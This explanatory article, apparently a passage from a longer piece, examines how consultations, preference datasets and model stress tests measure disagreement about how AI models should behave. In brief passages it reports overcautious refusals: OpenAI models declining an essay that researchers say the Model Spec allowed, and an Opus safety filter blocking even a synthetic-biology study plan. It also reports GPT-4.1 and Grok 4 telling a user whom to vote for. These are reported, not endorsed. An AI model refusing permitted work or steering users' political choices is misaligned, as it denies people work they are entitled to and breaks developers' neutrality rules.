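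Small and colleagues point out that some of the same subjects divided people when a statement framed them differently. Opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. The camps also agreed that safety was a priority but disagreed about whose drivers were safer. Consultations about AI face the same difficulty, because people can agree on a general rule and still want different responses in a particular case.

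### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write rules for a language model (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, who had already read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals.

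Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.) A typical participant therefore voted on no more than about 14 percent of the 275 statements. Polis filled in the missing votes with averages and sorted the participants into two groups.

Consensus scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. With two camps, a statement scores 0.70 if about 84 percent of each camp approves of it. Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarization index for each statement, equal to 1 minus the difference between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median index was 0.25, which would correspond to a split of 87.5 to 12.5 percent if nobody had passed.

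If everyone passes on a statement, both shares are zero and the index reaches its maximum of 1, although nobody has taken a side. To correct for this, Huang and colleagues multiply the index by the share of votes that weren't passes. The adjusted index had a median of 0.23, so passes hardly affect the conclusion that most statements had a clear majority. Neither version uses the camps, so neither shows whether the remaining disagreement is between camps.

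Participants broadly supported the statements that became rules on honesty, factual accuracy, respect for users, protection from self-harm, accessibility for people with disabilities, and presenting all sides of a question. Some rules, such as that the model should be as smart as possible, were so general that few people could oppose them. The high scores are therefore better evidence that people agree about aims than that they agree about difficult cases.

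The researchers also gave participants some statements they expected to be controversial. One put the collective good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Others concerned historical injustice, the needs of marginalized communities, and free speech when content is offensive.

To choose the final rules, Huang and colleagues added statements in order of score, highest first, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This produced a cut-off of 0.723, or about 85 percent approval in each group. They matched the number of ideas to make training and comparison easier, so the cut-off isn't a standard for how much agreement a rule should have.

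Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and performed equally well in language and mathematics. However, its answers to political survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of every American ideological group. The researchers think this is because it followed its rules on impartiality and so declined to answer more often. People from opposing political groups had agreed that the model should be neutral, and a neutral model doesn't reproduce either group's opinions.

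### Comparing people's rankings with OpenAI's rules

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about responses instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each prompt. OpenAI's researchers wrote the prompts to cover subjects on which people might reasonably want different behaviour. They then gave the Model Spec to a version of GPT-5 and asked it to rank the same responses.

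People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to the Model Spec, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others.

The 80 percent figure doesn't measure how much the participants agreed with one another. Suppose it means that, given two responses, a person's preference matches the model's 80 percent of the time. If 80 percent of people match the model on each pair, two people drawn at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. If instead everyone matches the model on 80 percent of the pairs and no one does on the rest, people always agree. The gaps could therefore reflect participants united against the rules, participants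 divided among themselves, or a mixture of both.

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. It also acknowledged that another model might interpret the Model Spec differently and that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its ranking.

### Criteria that conflict

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also asked the same participants to rate six criteria for responses to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and let them add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

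The criteria conflict in ways that a ranking would not show. One prompt came from a manager who considered women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants gave positive average ratings to both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that avoided scolding the manager. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the positively rated criteria included leaving out religious commentary unless the user requested it and providing relevant Islamic context. Requests for evidence from real trials of universal basic income and for arguments on both sides were less contested.

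These conflicts don't show how many people were on each side. Only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, so an "average" rating can be one person's opinion. The scoring formula reduces the influence of such criteria by multiplying each average by the fourth root of the number of raters. Even so, one person's rating of 10 counts as much as an average of 5 from 16 people.

Hitzig and colleagues released two versions of the data. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. For the hiring prompt, it contains neither the moral objection nor the neutral tone. The core version is easier to use for scoring a model, but it removes the disagreement that a developer might want to study.

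To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60 percent of comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, in 75 percent of comparisons for the full version and 76 percent for the core version. Part of the difference arises because people disagree with each other. If 65 percent of people prefer one response to another, even a score that always picks the majority's favourite will match the preferences of only 65 percent of individuals.

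### Starting with the disagreement

Consultations can also use divisive statements to decide what people should discuss. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI governance by vTaiwan, the civic project that had organized the discussion of Uber. Organizers used Polis to find the five statements that most divided people online, which participants then discussed. Their opinions moved and became less polarized overall, although the effect varied by statement. To attribute such changes to the discussion, researchers would need to compare the participants with similar people who did not take part.

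An earlier consultation, the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, asked 1,000 demographically representative Americans in June 2023 to submit and rank priorities for making AI safe. They used All Our Ideas, a website that shows people two statements at a time. This format is better suited to finding priorities than to identifying groups with different views. The participants favoured regulation and cared more about good governance than about specific risks. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results.

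No method can detect a group with a distinct view if none of its members take part. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some of the teams it funded found online recruits unusually optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. Most teams also struggled to reach people with poor access to digital technology. A consultation that recruits online may therefore show broad agreement partly because people with strong objections stayed away.

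### What users in different countries prefer

In consultations, people give their views on rules or selected cases, while other datasets record what people prefer in conversation with AI models. PRISM, published by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues in 2024, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. It links each person's scores for the models' responses to a detailed profile, so researchers can compare groups. But the participants chose what to talk about, so a difference between two groups' scores may come from their topics as well as their preferences.

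Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied significantly more than the responses of 21 leading models did. They then collected Community Alignment, the dataset discussed earlier, which contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries.

The finding affects every measure of disagreement that uses model responses, because people can only disagree about the options they are shown. Suppose half of a population wants an AI model to defer to family elders and the other half wants it to encourage independence. If all four candidate responses encourage independence, both groups will choose by length or tone, and the conflict won't appear in their votes. Collecting more votes on the same responses wouldn't help. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead had models generate deliberately varied responses, and found that training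 methods learned people's differing preferences better from these responses.

OpenAI dealt with the same problem in its collective alignment study by generating three of the four responses to represent different opinions on the best answer. This makes disagreement easier to detect, but the amount of disagreement depends on how different the researchers make the responses.

### Developers' published rules

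Developers also differ over how AI should behave. The table compares OpenAI's Model Spec with two older constitutions, Anthropic's from 2023 and the one from the American consultation.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Anthropic's constitution (2023) | Public constitution (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested opinions | Be objective by default, and present any point on the opinion spectrum | Less emphasis on impartiality than in the public's version | Be as unbiased and objective as possible on every topic |
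| Conspiracy theories | No topic is off limits, but rely on evidence | Do not endorse them | Avoid expanding on them |
| Tone toward users | Refuse neutrally and briefly | Avoid condescending or accusatory responses | Avoid judging or condemning users |

The three documents largely agree about tone. The clearest difference is that the public emphasized impartiality more than Anthropic did. Anthropic replaced its constitution with a much longer one in January 2026. Under the new version, the model should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, which is closer to OpenAI's position.

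Similar wording can still allow different behaviour. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, describe a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All the OpenAI models they tested refused. The researchers argue that the refusal broke the Model Spec's rule about presenting any point on the opinion spectrum, and cite the Spec's example of a model writing a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing.

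Their reading is disputable. Whether vaccines do more harm than good is largely factual, and the Spec also requires factual accuracy. By contrast, a business plan for a tobacco company doesn't have to claim that smoking is safe. Two developers could publish identical rules and still disagree about this essay, so a comparison of rules should include specific cases.

### Differences among models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such cases. They began with 3,307 values that Anthropic researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, along with versions in which the user already favoured one value. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

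Twelve models responded: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers automatically matched each model's response to this scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' positions. Every scenario has two values, so the researchers calculated the score for both and kept the larger one.

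At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 sufficiently varied scenarios, and more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most models. These figures are weak evidence of how often models differ in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to force a choice between values. They are also compatible with Zhang, Milli and colleagues' finding that models vary less than people, because models can differ on many difficult requests and still cover a narrower range of responses than people want.

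A standard deviation can't show whether the models split into opposing groups. The researchers treated 1.5 as high disagreement. If six models score 1 and the other six score 4, the standard deviation is 1.5. If eleven score 0 and one scores 6, it is 1.66, so a single outlier can produce a higher standard deviation than an even split.

The choice of models also determines how much each developer affects the standard deviation. If all five Anthropic models score 5 and the other seven models score 1, the standard deviation is 1.97. If only xAI's model scores 5 and the other eleven score 1, it is 1.11, which is below the threshold. In both cases one developer differs from the other three by four points, but Anthropic has five models in the comparison and xAI has one.

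### What disagreement reveals about the rules

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among models pointed to problems in OpenAI's rules. Three models from different companies judged whether the responses of OpenAI's five models complied with the Model Spec. The table gives results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind. A response is "flagged" if most of the judges found it noncompliant or ambiguous.

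| Scenarios | At least one response flagged | All five responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most to their argument because five very different responses should include at least one that follows the rules. If all five fail, the rules may contradict each other. In one example, answering a request for information was consistent with a rule about assuming good intentions but risky under another rule. A developer could use disagreement to choose which scenarios to inspect first.

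However, in about 95 percent of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, the five responses either all passed or split between passing and failing, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of a contradiction. Models might also break consistent rules because a request is difficult. The judges often disagreed too, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the response because it contained no falsehoods, while another considered the omissions a breach of factual accuracy.

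### Why a model's output is uncertain evidence

A model's behaviour is imperfect evidence of its developer's opinion. The study did find patterns by company. Responses from Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, those from OpenAI's models efficiency, and those from Google and xAI models emotional depth. However, the study used Claude 4 Opus to identify these values, so using another model might have produced different patterns. For some values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company differed too much to show a common pattern.

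The strongest reason for caution is that models from one company often contradict one another. After the researchers removed similar scenarios, 26,295 remained in which OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly, although the company had trained them all to follow the same Model Spec. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed strongly in 9,245 scenarios. The researchers attribute the difference on some biology questions to a separate safety filter on Opus, which blocked even a request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

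A model's individual responses can also conflict with what its developer wants. When a user demanded to know whom to vote for, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. The researchers describe Grok's answer as a clear case of misalignment, not as xAI's political position. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports tests of how well the company's models follow its rules and acknowledges room for improvement. A pattern repeated across many prompts and several of a company's models is better evidence of the company's preferences than a single answer, and a published rule is better evidence than either. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current models.

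### Five developers and one dissenter

Even if each developer's view were known, the measured amount of disagreement would depend on how the analyst weighted the companies. Suppose four developers allow a model to write one-sided political arguments and a fifth forbids it. If every company counts equally, the fifth developer's disagreement with each of the others means that four of the ten possible pairs disagree, or 40 percent.

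Now suppose the analyst draws two users at random, each of whom uses one developer's model, and asks whether they face different rules.

| Dissenter's share of users | Chance that two users face different rules |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.04 |
| 20% | 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32 |
| 60% | 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48 |

If developers have equal shares of users, the result is 0.32 instead of 0.40 because two users can have the same developer. The weighted figure describes the rules that users encounter. It doesn't measure whether users agree with those rules, which many may not know exist.

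The five developers also aren't a random sample, so it's unclear what wider group the usual margins of error and significance tests would describe. Their decisions aren't independent either, since companies hire from one another, read one another's rules and respond to the same laws. The figure also depends heavily on which companies the analyst includes. Adding a sixth developer that forbids one-sided arguments would raise the share of disagreeing pairs from 40 to 53 percent, while adding one that allows them would lower it to 33 percent. With so few companies, a table naming each one and quoting its rule is more informative than an index.

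### Current uses and proposals

Organizations have already put some of these methods into practice, but others are only suggestions.

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Choosing divisive statements for public discussion | In use by vTaiwan |
| Revising a developer's rules after comparing them with people's rankings | In use at OpenAI since 2025 |
| Training a model on rules that several camps support | Research experiment by Huang and colleagues |
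| Scoring models against criteria that people wrote | Research prototype by Hitzig and colleagues |
| Giving rules with higher consensus scores more weight in training | Possibility raised by Huang and colleagues |
| Revising rules where models disagree most | Proposal by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues |
| Offering several sets of default behaviour for people with different values | Possibility raised by OpenAI |
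| Weighting disagreement among developers by their users | Hypothetical example only |

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback of this kind as a continuing investment, but the company decides which changes to adopt. In 2025 its internal reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that weren't visible in individual prompts, such as mass political manipulation. They could therefore reject a widely supported preference for reasons that participants had no chance to consider.

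A developer could avoid forcing one answer on everyone by offering several sets of defaults, but it would need much better evidence about camps than the consultations have produced. It would need to know that the camps persist across subjects and that their members would choose the defaults designed for them. It would also have to decide which rules should stay the same for everyone, and people may disagree about that too.
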